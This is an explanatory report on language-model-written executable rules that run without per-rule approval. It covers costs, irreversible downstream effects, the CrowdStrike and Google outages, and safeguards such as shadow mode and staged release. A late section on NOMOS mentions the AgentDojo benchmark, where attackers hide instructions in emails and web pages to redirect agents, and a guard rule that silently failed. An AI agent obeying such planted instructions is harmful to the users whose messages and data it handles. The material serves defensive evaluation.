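# Executable rules written by language models and run without a person approving each one: risks, sandboxing and review

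## How a model-written rule is stored and run, and why deleting it does not undo it

An executable rule is a condition and a result, written as code or a formal pattern, that a program can apply to a case without help from a person or an AI model. Banks, shops and websites have long used such rules to decline payments, filter mail and sort goods. A typical rule files any product with "wedding band" in its title under rings. *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues, 2015) describes how WalmartLabs, Walmart's technology arm, used rules to help sort millions of products into more than 5,000 types. The paper notes that industrial systems often hold tens of thousands of rules.

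People wrote those rules, but large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write them too. Some systems now save model-written rules and run them on live cases without a person's approval. Each rule then keeps sorting, blocking or paying, with no further involvement from the model, until someone removes it. Removing a rule is easy, but its earlier effects may be hard to repair.

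### Four steps from a prompt to an act

*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write rules intended to predict which startup founders will succeed. The model received a description of the data, eight example rules and 120 founder profiles, and was asked for 30 rules, each a short Python expression. One rule is true for any founder who attended a university ranked in the world's top 50 and has already sold a company or taken one public. Applying it takes no understanding of language, because a program only has to compare a ranking with 50 and count the entries in two lists.

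Next, software saves the rule in a rule store, the database or collection of files from which rules are later loaded. For example, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe in *Confidently Wrong* an engine they built at the company Aethis, which is using it in a UK immigration pilot to prepare eligibility evaluations for solicitors. Language models read the legislation and draft the rules, and the system keeps them in a persistent store, each with a link to the clause it came from. Unlike an ordinary chatbot answer, a saved rule remains after the session that produced it ends.

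A rule executor then loads the stored rule and applies it to each new case. Mahesh and colleagues compile the model's Python into functions and run it unchanged. The Aethis engine instead translates a restricted rule language into logical constraints, which a solver evaluates, so it never runs the model's output directly. Either way, the executor returns a verdict, such as "allow", "block" or a label.

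Finally, other software acts on the verdict. In the fraud-detection system in *ARMS* (2020), which uses no language model, each rule accepts a card transaction, declines it or raises an alert, and a priority order decides the outcome when rules disagree. At WalmartLabs the verdict was a product type, which determined the shelf on walmart.com where customers would find the item. The rule only returns a value, and a payment service, warehouse system or mail server then takes the action that affects other people.

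Systems differ in what happens between saving a rule and running it. For the clinical guidelines in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the rule code, and the authors then checked it by hand, corrected it and froze it. At Aethis, experts write test cases that the rules must pass. They can also read the rules, but the tests are the main check. *RuleChef* (2026) describes a system that accepts a model's change to a rule set only if it improves results on held-out examples. Human review is optional.

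Mahesh and colleagues use statistical filters and no human annotation. A rule survives if the founders it matches succeed more often than average, if a difference that large would arise by luck less than 5% of the time, and if it matches between 1% and 50% of founders. They tested 30 candidates in each round, so one or two would be expected to pass the 5% test even if none of the 30 predicted success. They accept this because later stages check the rules again. But their list of the best second-round rules includes four that match fewer than 1% of founders, one of them only about 17 people out of 4,500. This seems inconsistent with the stated filter, and it shows why automatic filters need checking too.

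### Why anyone would do this

The main reason to have a model write a rule instead of judging every case is cost, because the bill for judging grows with the number of cases and the bill for writing a rule does not. Mahesh and colleagues had 30 rules and 4,500 founders, so asking a model whether each rule fits each founder would have taken 135,000 questions per round, but they made only one call per round.

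Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, measured the saving on 400 tasks in which a program must turn a request into the right function call. Models charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens once, while asking the model directly took 552 tokens every time. The number of cases at which the two methods cost the same is

break-even = tokens to write the code ÷ (tokens per case with the model − tokens per case with the code)

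and since the finished code uses no tokens at all, this comes to 9,600 ÷ 552, or about 17 cases. At 1,000 cases the code had used 57 times fewer tokens. It was also much faster, with a median of 4.5 milliseconds per case against about two seconds.

The other reason is that results are repeatable. Trooskens and colleagues got identical output every time from the compiled code, but only 95% of the time from the model, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from its answers. A model can also change without its customers being told, while a stored rule keeps giving the same answers. Simpson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 58 insurance scenarios in March 2026 and again in April, with the same prompt and under the same model name, and its score rose from 96.6% to 100%. Nobody had announced a change, and even an improvement is a problem if it is unannounced and the firm has told a regulator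 how accurate its system is.

Trooskens and colleagues also tried to extract fields such as invoice number, date and total from 5,680 scanned invoices. Fixed text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields right, because vendors lay out their invoices differently and the scans were poor. The model got 80.0% right. They therefore had code run the overall process and call the model only to read the document. Rules replace the model where the case is already stored as clean fields in a database.

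A rule that gives the same result every time can still be wrong. In the function-call test, 16 of the 400 compiled programs were syntactically valid but gave wrong answers. A comparison with known correct outputs caught them. Without it, they would have run smoothly and returned wrong values, which Trooskens and colleagues call silent failures. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drafted rule in their own engine also gives "incorrect but deterministic results".

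### An invented example: the cancelled orders

In this made-up example, an online shop loses money to chargebacks, which happen when a buyer disputes a card payment and the bank takes the money back from the seller. The shop's policy is to cancel new orders from any delivery address with three or more chargebacks. A language model turns this policy into a rule. The shop's database stores chargebacks and ordinary refunds in one table, with a column to tell them apart, but the model's rule doesn't check that column. The rule runs without errors, but it cancels orders from any address with three or more chargebacks and refunds combined. It therefore stops fraudsters but also customers who have only returned three purchases.

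The shop takes 40,000 orders a day, and 0.5% of them are false matches, meaning cases to which a rule applies although it should not. That makes 200 wrongly cancelled orders a day. Nobody notices for six days, so the total is 1,200. In general:

wrong acts = cases per day × false-match rate × days until someone notices

The false-match rate here is a share of all orders, which makes the rule look better than it is. The rule gives the right result for at least 99.5% of orders, but if it also cancels 50 fraudulent orders a day, 200 of its 250 daily cancellations are wrong. A test that reports only overall accuracy would not show this.

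Automation makes this error more harmful because it handles more cases per day. A clerk who misread the policy in the same way and checked 400 orders a day would wrongly cancel two.

This could plausibly go unnoticed for six days. The software logs no error because the rule runs without failing. Some customers will assume their card was declined, and the shop's staff may see chargebacks fall, which was the purpose of the rule.

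On the sixth day someone deletes the rule, which stops further errors, but 1,200 orders are still cancelled. What the shop can do about them depends on the kind of action. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, into four groups by how far they can be undone. Some change nothing, such as reading a file. Some can be reversed exactly, such as setting a flag, which the program can then unset. Others can only be compensated for, such as sending a mistaken email, which the sender can follow with a correction. The last group, which includes settled payments, has no remedy or only one that is too burdensome.

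The effects of the shop's cancellations fall into these classes. Staff can set an order's status back to "open" if the goods are still in stock. The shop cannot unsend the cancellation email and can only apologise. A customer who needed a birthday present by Thursday has bought it elsewhere and may not come back.

Zhai and colleagues studied users who change their request while an agent is halfway through it. They prove that better planning cannot remove the work of compensating for a mistaken action once it has happened. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, so it organizes the problem more than it reveals anything new about it. But the point also applies to stored rules. The damage from a wrong verdict depends on what the shop has set that verdict to trigger, and a better rule executor does not change that damage.

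### The argument that a stored rule is irreversible in effect

A rule is irreversible in effect if someone can delete it immediately but nobody can fully undo what other software did in response to its verdicts. Four points of varying strength support applying this description to model-written rules that run without approval.

A stored rule outlives the session that produced it. A model that confuses refunds with chargebacks while answering a question gives one bad answer, but a rule containing the same mistake can repeat it each time it runs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that update themselves, makes the central point that content that is harmless as passing context can become dangerous once a system turns it into a standing rule, even if the content doesn't change. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues,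 2026), another survey, adds that by the time such stored material takes effect, the situation that produced it has passed and the user who was there has often gone, so there may be nobody left who remembers what the rule was for.

The rule also repeats its mistake on every similar case, and rules that people wrote have caused large outages that way. Models, too, can repeat a mistake consistently. Simpson and colleagues took seven scenarios that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong and ran each one ten more times, and it was wrong all 70 times. When they repeated the test in April, most of those errors had disappeared without any action by the model's users, whereas a wrong rule in a rule store stays wrong until it is changed.

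A rule's verdicts can also feed into other systems. Analysts at WalmartLabs sometimes wrote a rule, ran it, removed its mistakes and added the remaining results to the training data for the company's classifiers. If no person removes the mistakes, false matches become training examples. In the shop, each wrongly cancelled order might put a "fraud" label on an address. Another rule might then raise the risk score of every account that shares a phone number with that address, and next month a model might write new rules from the labelled cases. Deleting the original rule does not remove the training examples, labels, scores or new rules that came from it.

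Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of cleanup. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it, and only 27 offered any way to roll something back. They add that the 27 mix three different things: restoring a stored fact, undoing a half-finished task, and reversing an action in the outside world. The last is the rarest. These counts cover research papers, so they do not measure how often companies manage to clean up after a bad rule.

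Deleting a rule does not undo its actions, mainly because they happen outside the rule store. If a shop restores Monday's copy of its database, that does not reverse the emails it has sent or the cards it has charged since then. Restoring can even make matters worse. Ding and colleagues discuss work showing that an agent restored to an earlier saved state may resend its requests in slightly different form, so that an outside service treats them as new and a payment goes out twice.

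### The objection: a rule is the easiest thing to correct

Many engineers would say the opposite. They store rules because rules are easy to fix. *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Google Cloud system for correcting the output of AI agents, describes corrections stored as rules as "immediate, editable, and reversible". Every rule in the system has an on/off flag, and the software saves a dated copy of the whole rule base before any change. The rules in *ARMS* could also be switched on and off at any time.

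A trained model's behaviour, by contrast, depends on a very large set of learned numbers, its weights. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues report that when WalmartLabs' learned classifiers made a mistake, it was often hard to find the reason. Even after the developers found it, it was unclear whether to correct the training data, add more data, add new features or adjust the settings. Often no developer was free to look, so analysts with little or no programming background wrote a rule to patch the behaviour, and the developers dealt with the cause when they had time.

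A model that judged each order separately and made the same mistake would also cancel 1,200 orders, and so would a large enough team of clerks. The cancellations cannot be undone, whoever or whatever made them. A stored rule may even make the cleanup easier, since one query can list every order it cancelled, provided that the executor recorded which rule produced each verdict. Agent Gym keeps this kind of record.

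The objection is mostly right, since a stored rule is one of the easiest things in a software system to remove. But it leaves out the last term of the formula, the days until someone notices. Switching a rule off takes one database write, and someone has to know that it needs switching off. Agent Gym has flags and backups, but it does not yet track how well each rule performs, queue old rules for review or set expiry dates, and it lists these as future work. WalmartLabs had to monitor its system constantly, sampling the results against a floor of 92% correct, because a fast off-switch helps only if people also notice the problem quickly. The low cost of rules also increases the number of cases. A shop that pays for a model call on each order has a reason to limit how many orders it checks, while a shop that uses a rule can check them all.

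Deleting a rule stops it from doing further harm, but does not undo acts already carried out or correct labels and rules already derived from its verdicts. How much that matters depends on the last of the four steps. If the verdict only tags a record, and staff can correct the tag before anyone relies on it, the rule is about as reversible as its defenders think. If the verdict causes something to be cancelled, paid or sent, most of the protection has to come before the act.

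A shop can get some of that protection by choosing a milder action. *Fraud prevention rules*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, advises sellers who write their own rules to consider sending payments to a person for review before blocking them. If the shop's 200 orders had been held for a day, they would have been late, some customers would have complained, and someone might have looked into it.

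### Checks that come before the act

Per-rule sign-off means that a named person approves each rule before it runs on live cases. That one approval covers every case that follows. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, work on a neighbouring problem, human approval before an irreversible act. Their system records the decision and the evidence behind it, and software checks that record against the pending act before allowing it. They have tested this on made-up plans and on 271,035 recorded runs, but not yet in live use. Sign-off depends on how well the approver understands the rule. A manager who saw "three or more" in the shop's rule would have to know how the refund table works to spot the mistake.

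Replay means running a new rule on recorded past cases to see what it would have done. For example, whenever a seller adds or changes a rule, Stripe searches earlier payments for matches and lets the seller inspect them. A small sample can easily miss false matches. With a false-match rate of 0.5%, a replay on 100 randomly chosen past orders has about a 61% chance of containing none (0.995^100). It takes about 600 orders to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A replay on a full day's orders would turn up about 200 false matches, but a person must still look at them to see that they are ordinary customers.

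In shadow mode the rule runs on live cases and the system records its verdicts, but nothing acts on them. Stripe lets a seller do this by setting the share of matching payments that a rule affects to 0%. The same setting allows a staged release, in which the rule applies to a small share of cases at first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. At 5%, the shop would have wrongly cancelled about ten orders a day instead of 200, although ten complaints are also easier to overlook. The default is 100%, so a seller who wants a cautious start has to lower it. Stripe also has a language-model assistant that drafts rules from a plain description. The seller sees how the draft performs on recent payments, then decides whether to add it.

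A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks, functions and computing resources running code can reach. It guards against code that does something it should not while it runs, but the shop's rule only reads a count, compares it with three and returns the word "cancel", which any sensible sandbox would allow. The harm comes afterwards, when the order system acts on that result as designed.

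## Two outages caused by stored rules that people wrote

Detection engineers at the security company CrowdStrike wrote one of the rules in this section. The other was a policy in Google's quota system, which limits how many requests each customer may send. Google at first called the faulty record an "automated quota update", so ordinary software may have filled it in. No language model wrote either rule, but the cases are relevant because software sent each rule to every machine or region that used it, and all of them ran it at about the same time. Software can distribute model-written rules in the same way.

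In both outages, the rule executor crashed when it tried to apply the rule. Some of the remedies that both companies adopted would not help with a rule that runs without crashing but cancels the wrong orders.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Before Google Cloud answers a customer's request, a program called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and has not exceeded a quota. Each region runs its own copy of the program, which reads policies from a database in that region. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies any policy change to every region almost instantly.

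Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to two changes made two weeks apart. On 29 May, engineers added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. They released it region by region, but the new code never ran during the release because no policy used the check yet. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. Service Control had no code to handle missing values, so it crashed when it read the blank fields. Each time it restarted, it read the same record and crashed again.

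Google (2025) listed more than 70 affected cloud products, plus Gmail, Google Drive and eight other office products. Servers that customers already had running were not affected, but new requests failed. Ventrata warned its customers that some checkout orders and payments might fail.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The May code included an off switch, which Google calls a "red button", for the part of the program that read these policies. The switch was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40, after which the faulty record could cause no further harm.

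Recovery took much longer. According to Google, every region except us-central1 had recovered by 12:48 p.m., two hours after the policy change. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random and increasing time before each retry, but Service Control did not. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases, and full recovery in the region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

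Some services then had a backlog to work through. The status updates collected in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) show that Dataflow, a data-processing service, was back to normal at 5:10 p.m. and Vertex AI, which runs machine-learning models, at 6:18 p.m. So the rule was out of action after 40 minutes, but its effects on Google's own systems lasted about seven and a half hours. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of research on running online services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) write that rolling back a bad release removes the cause, but recovery is complete only when service levels and the queues of waiting work have returned to an acceptable state. That standard does not count losses such as a buyer giving up after a failed checkout.

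Google had two safeguards, a gradual release and an off switch. The gradual release covered the code but did not catch the fault, because the crash occurred only when the code and the blank record were combined. Google concluded that a feature flag, which turns a new feature on for a few projects at a time, starting with the company's own, would have caught it. The off switch worked, but Google's public status page ran on the systems that had failed, so the first notice to customers came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers had also put their monitoring on Google Cloud, and it failed too.

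### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error can crash the whole machine. The sensor contains machine-learning models, but it also applies rules that CrowdStrike's engineers write and send out over the network. Each rule fills in the fields of a template, and any field can hold a text pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything.

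In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because the first four rules all had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed that value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one with a real pattern in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported relevant activity, the sensor looked for the missing value, read past the end of its list in memory, and crashed the machine.

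CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations that run critical services, and the outage disrupted air travel and health care. Experts have called it the largest IT outage of all time, according to CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO*.

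Withdrawing the rule protected machines that had not yet received it. A machine that had already crashed needed to start up, connect to the network and download the corrected file before it crashed again, but CrowdStrike's driver loads early during startup. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told customers to restart the machine, preferably on a wired connection to get online faster. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, and might need a recovery key if its disk was encrypted. One way to repair a cloud server was to detach its virtual disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the bad file and move the disk back.

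CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By the afternoon of 24 July, Pacific time, the number of its Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been the week before the update. By 29 July it was about 99%, which is roughly normal because the number varies by about 1% from week to week. These percentages count all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back online on 24 July must have been lower. Removing the rule had taken 78 minutes, but undoing its effects took almost 11 days.

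CrowdStrike had several checks, and the faulty rule or its template passed all of them:

- The developers ran 12 automated test cases on the template. Every one had a wildcard in the 21st field.
- A stress test on 5 March used a rule designed to match any possible value, so it did not exercise the 21st field either.
- A program called the Content Validator compared each new rule with the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields and the new rule used 21, so the rule passed. The validator did not compare the rule with what the sensor actually supplied.
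- The four earlier rules had worked. CrowdStrike wrote that it released the July rules partly because of this record and its trust in the validator.

The rule was correct according to the definition, but the definition did not match the rule executor, and no test ran a rule that would have exposed the mismatch.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, first on its own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to the rules, which CrowdStrike described as "configuration data" rather than code. Google had made a similar distinction, releasing code region by region but copying policies everywhere in seconds. This is a natural mistake, since a stored rule sits in a database like any other data but has the effects of code when it runs. A rule that a model writes and saves as a database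 row could easily skip a company's normal release process for the same reason.

### How the remedies work

After the outages, both companies promised to distribute rules more gradually and handle errors better. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several remedies. It is a gateway that PayPal built on Envoy, an open-source program for forwarding network traffic. PayPal's staff and software send requests to language models through the gateway, which more than 12,000 developers use. Its rules set who may use which model and how much they may spend. Administrators write these rules, just as people wrote the rules in the two outages.

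The gateway always counts spending, and a separate switch controls whether anything happens when someone reaches a limit. For a trial with a limited group of users, the switch has three settings: off, shadow and authoritative. New rules normally start in shadow mode, and administrators turn on enforcement once they understand the results. Starting in shadow mode is especially important at PayPal because a new budget counts money already spent. If an administrator creates a monthly cap on the 20th, it covers spending since the 1st and can block people immediately.

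A rule in shadow mode still runs, although its verdict has no effect, so shadow mode doesn't help if running the rule crashes the executor. For example, the CrowdStrike update crashed machines even though its stated purpose was to gather data on possible new attack techniques. To protect against crashes too, a company has to run the shadow copy in a separate process or on a few machines.

CrowdStrike now releases each new rule in stages, first to a small test group (a canary) and then to a series of larger groups (rings). After each stage it waits and checks data from the machines for crashes, slow performance and sudden rises in false alarms, then either moves the rule to the next ring or withdraws it. If the July rule had gone first to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. That is still a lot, so the first group should be smaller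 and preferably made up of the company's own machines.

The argument against staging is that it takes time. CrowdStrike sends out rules separately from the sensor so that it can respond quickly to new attacks, and a rule that has reached only the first ring protects almost nobody. Google also had a reason to copy quota data quickly, since a worldwide quota should be the same in every region. It still decided to copy such data in stages, whatever the business need. That seems right for most rules. Both faults caused crashes almost immediately, so even a short pause after the first group would probably have exposed them.

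An off switch has to exist before the emergency, and using it still takes time, as Google's outage shows. Google spent about 25 of the 40 minutes finding the cause and preparing the switch, and the rest rolling it out. The switch also has to reach the machines that need it. Google controlled the servers that were crashing, but CrowdStrike's correction could not reach a customer's laptop that kept crashing before it got online.

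Someone also has to decide what happens to cases while a rule is off or broken. Google plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that a request goes through if a check cannot run. PayPal's gateway rejects the request if an access or data protection check cannot run, because its designers think a rule that silently stops working during an outage doesn't count as a rule. Failing open would have prevented most of Google's outage, but it could cause a leak if the failed check was one that keeps card numbers away from outside companies.

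**Keeping the last working version.** At PayPal, a rule change goes first into a permanent store. A program then packs the rules into a numbered bundle, and each copy of the gateway regularly checks for a new bundle and tries to load it. If loading fails, that copy keeps using the last bundle that worked. If a copy is starting up and its first bundle fails to compile, it does not serve requests.

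This creates a new risk that an administrator will save a rule and wrongly believe it is in force. The gateway therefore reports the saved revision and the enforced revision separately. It also records every change in an append-only log. Each policy change is saved in the same database transaction as its log entry, so neither can be saved without the other.

Keeping the last version helps only if the fault appears while the rule is loading. CrowdStrike's sensor accepted the July file and crashed a little later, when it first applied the rule. To handle such cases, an executor has to detect its own repeated crashes. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* describes a feature that does this and automatically switches the system into safe mode.

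### Which remedies catch a rule that runs but is wrong

| Remedy | Rule that crashes the executor or fails to load | Rule that runs normally but gives wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Format and memory checks | Catch it, if they match what the executor really does | Miss it |
| Keeping the last working version | Catches it if loading fails | Misses it |
| Safe mode after repeated crashes | Limits the damage | Misses it |
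| Shadow mode | Reveals it, but the crash still happens | Catches it if someone studies the results |
| Staged release | Catches it in the first group | Catches it only if someone measures false matches |
| Off switch | Stops it once someone notices, usually within minutes | Stops it once someone notices, perhaps after days |

Like the shop's rule for cancelling orders, a well-formed rule with a wrong threshold raises no alarm, so remedies that depend on a crash or a loading error don't take effect.

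PayPal's budget rules illustrate the limits of each check. Suppose an administrator means to cap spending at $100 a day, $400 a week and $1,000 a month, but leaves a zero off each number. The gateway requires the monthly cap to be higher than the weekly one, and the weekly cap higher than the daily one. Caps of $10, $40 and $100 meet that requirement, so the bundle loads. In shadow mode, however, the results would probably show a large share of the staff over their limits, which an administrator could hardly miss.

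If the amounts are right but the rule applies to the wrong department, the results would show a believable number of people over the limit, and only someone who knew whom the cap was for would spot the error. A staged release can also miss errors that produce believable results. CrowdStrike's rings include a check for spikes in false alarms, which would catch a rule that flags thousands of harmless programs, but a rule that wrongly flags a few each day could pass through every ring.

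PayPal therefore combines shadow mode with human approval for some changes. When a business unit's administrator asks to change a spending cap, the request goes to a queue unless the platform allows automatic approval. Only a platform administrator can approve it, and nobody can approve their own request. The system can also tie an approval to the exact change the approver read, so that it detects any later edit. Administrators can switch off a model for their own unit without approval. Sasidharan and colleagues report the gateway's speed and reliability in detail but do not say how many faulty rules shadow mode or approval stopped, so the case for these two checks rests on how they work and on the company's experience.

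## What goes wrong when a model turns a written policy into enforced rules

PayPal's administrators write their own spending rules, so at least one person knows what each rule is for. When a language model writes the rules from a policy document, nobody may have thought about a particular rule before it starts blocking things. The model can also make different kinds of mistakes, such as writing rules that look sensible but can never work.

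*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) counts these mistakes in a system that turns a company's written policy into rules that allow or block an AI agent's tool calls, such as a request to cancel a booking or refund an order. Software checks the rules and puts them into force without a person approving each one. The main tests use τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which one model plays a customer-service agent that has to follow the written policy of an airline or an online shop, and another plays the customer. In these tests, gemma-4-26B, a model small enough for a company to run on its own machines, played both parts and wrote the rules.

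### From a policy sentence to a rule

Each rule has a condition, a list of the tools it applies to, the policy sentence it came from and a type, either "forbidden" or "precondition". A forbidden rule blocks a call while its condition holds. For example, the airline's policy says that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", so the rule blocks the tool that changes flights when the ticket is basic economy. A precondition rule blocks a call until its condition holds. For example, the agent cannot cancel a booking until the customer has said yes.

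Forbidden rules and precondition rules behave differently when a fact is missing. If the system has no record of the ticket's cabin class, the condition "the ticket is basic economy" is not true, so the forbidden rule allows the change without an error. If the system has no record of a confirmation, the precondition rule blocks the call and the agent gets an error message naming the rule. Because forbidden rules fail silently, the compiler generally uses preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

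The rule executor takes its facts only from tool call results and the customer's messages. It ignores the agent's claim that the customer agreed, since an attacker might have tricked the agent into making it. Each confirmation also covers only one attempt, so an agent whose booking fails on a formatting error has to ask the customer again before it retries.

A policy becomes a set of rules in four passes:

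1. Parse: software splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each one came from.
2. Extract: the model proposes candidate rules for each clause by completing the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list. Software then works out whether the rule is forbidden or a precondition. In an earlier version the model wrote more freely, and some rules came out backwards and blocked the permitted case. The model's answers vary, so it goes through the policy five times.
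3. Resolve: software checks each candidate, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps only rules that appear in a majority of the five attempts.
4. Materialize: software writes the surviving rules to a file, with a report of every repair and rejection.

People prepare 34 conditions across three domains, along with a small program to evaluate each condition. The model writes no code and only connects policy sentences to these conditions and to tools, which also limits the harm a bad rule can do.

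### Rules that could not work

The third pass compares the candidate rule with the list of tools and the arguments each tool accepts, without using the policy text again. It also uses two tables that people prepare, one showing which tools can satisfy each condition and the other which arguments each condition reads. The checks take milliseconds and need no language model.

The most damaging defect came from the shop's policy, which tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the only two that perform authentication, which look up a customer by email or by name and postcode, so the rule would have prevented the agent from doing anything for any customer. A simple software check fixes this defect by removing from the list of blocked tools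 any that can satisfy the rule's own condition. The repaired rule still blocks ten other tools until the customer is authenticated.

The airline candidates also required unnecessary confirmations. The policy requires the customer's agreement before the agent changes the booking database, but the model applied this to eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so an agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. Software now limits confirmation rules to tools that make changes.

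Some rules checked an argument that the guarded tool does not have. For example, the model attached the clause on travel insurance to the tool for changing flights, which takes no insurance argument. Other candidate rules required authentication at the airline, which has no authentication tools, so they could never be satisfied. The largest group applied to "all tools" where the policy gave no basis for that and software could not narrow the rule down.

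| What happened to the candidates | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five attempts | 79 | 53 |
| Rule blocked the tools that would satisfy it (repaired) | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demanded confirmation for lookups (repaired) | 5 | 0 |
| Rule read an argument the tool lacks | 8 (rejected) | 1 (repaired) |
| Nothing could satisfy the condition (rejected) | 5 | 0 |
| Rule applied to all tools without a basis (rejected) | 11 | 2 |
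| Too few of the five attempts produced the rule (rejected) | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

Structural defects, which stop a rule from working properly, affected 29 of the 79 airline candidates (36.7%) and 7 of the 53 retail candidates (13.2%). No candidate named a tool that does not exist.

Most of the candidate rules that were not enforced were duplicates, because the model had read the same policy five times. Of the 79 airline candidates, 27 were rejected, 42 were merged and 10 were enforced. Of the 53 retail candidates, 3 were rejected, 45 were merged and 5 were enforced. The merged and enforced counts include the repaired candidates, which went on to the vote.

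To test the checks, Yu and colleagues drew a separate set of candidates, 69 for the airline and 46 for retail, and compiled it with and without them. With all the checks, they got 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could function. With no checks, they got 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules, but 8 and 3 of these, more than half in each domain, could not function. The unchecked retail set included the authentication deadlock.

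A stronger model didn't remove the problem. When a frontier-scale model compiled the airline policy, 6 of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument that the tool doesn't have. Five of those concerned the same insurance clause, which this model had attached to the baggage tool instead. Another rule required authentication before all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call. That rule reached the finished file, and the executor dropped it only because the executor repeats most of the checks each time it loads a file. These counts come from one compilation of one policy, so they show that a frontier model can still produce these defects, but not how often it does.

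The checks can also miss conflicts between rules because they mostly examine one rule at a time. Two rules can each pass even if each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues built a file with two such rules, and it loaded without being flagged.

They also found a silent failure on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, bills and web pages that an agent reads. One rule was meant to block messages to recipients the user had not named. Its condition read an argument called "recipient", but the email tool calls that argument "recipients", so the condition was never true and the rule allowed everything. In the office tasks, five of the six pairings of a rule with a tool never took effect, for this reason or a similar one. The rule file made the office look protected, but 7.7% of attacks succeeded, against 7.3% with no rules. After they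 added a check for this mismatch and compiled the policy again, no attack succeeded on the office tasks.

### Replaying rules over old conversations

A rule can pass every structural check and still block the wrong action. During development on a third domain, a phone company, the policy said to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model produced a rule that used valid tools and arguments but forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

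Yu and colleagues caught the problem by replaying recorded conversations in which the agent had worked without any rules. They kept only the conversations that the benchmark scored as successful, ran the new rules over them, and counted how often each rule would have refused a call to each tool. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). More than half of the successful conversations included a payment request.

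The same condition also guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. They judge each pairing of a rule with a tool separately, because deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful protection.

They flag a pairing when it refuses at least 90% of the calls. The threshold is that high because a correct rule can also refuse many calls from an agent that ignored the policy. In the airline conversations, the confirmation requirement would have refused 5 of 6 bookings, mostly because the agent had made a second change after getting only one confirmation. No airline or retail pairing reached 90%, and one airline pairing had no recorded calls to test.

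A 90% threshold can only catch a rule that is almost completely backwards. The shop's rule for cancelling orders, which counted refunds as chargebacks, refused only 0.5% of orders, so it would have passed easily. The method also depends on knowing which old conversations went well. A benchmark includes this information, but a company would need another sign, such as whether the customer complained.

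### What the rules achieved, and what they cost

With the enforced rules, the share of state-changing calls (those that book, cancel or alter something) that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, so that the enforced rules weren't used to evaluate themselves.

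The fall at the airline came partly from the agent making fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, because the executor refused 226 attempts. But the agent also completed more tasks, 47.6% against 39.2%, and the share it completed in all five attempts rose from 20% to 32%. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, though the gains for two, three and four attempts in a row are. Higher task success makes sense because a forbidden cancellation leaves the booking database in the wrong state, which the benchmark counts as a failure. In retail, the agent made about as many changes as before, and task success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could be chance.

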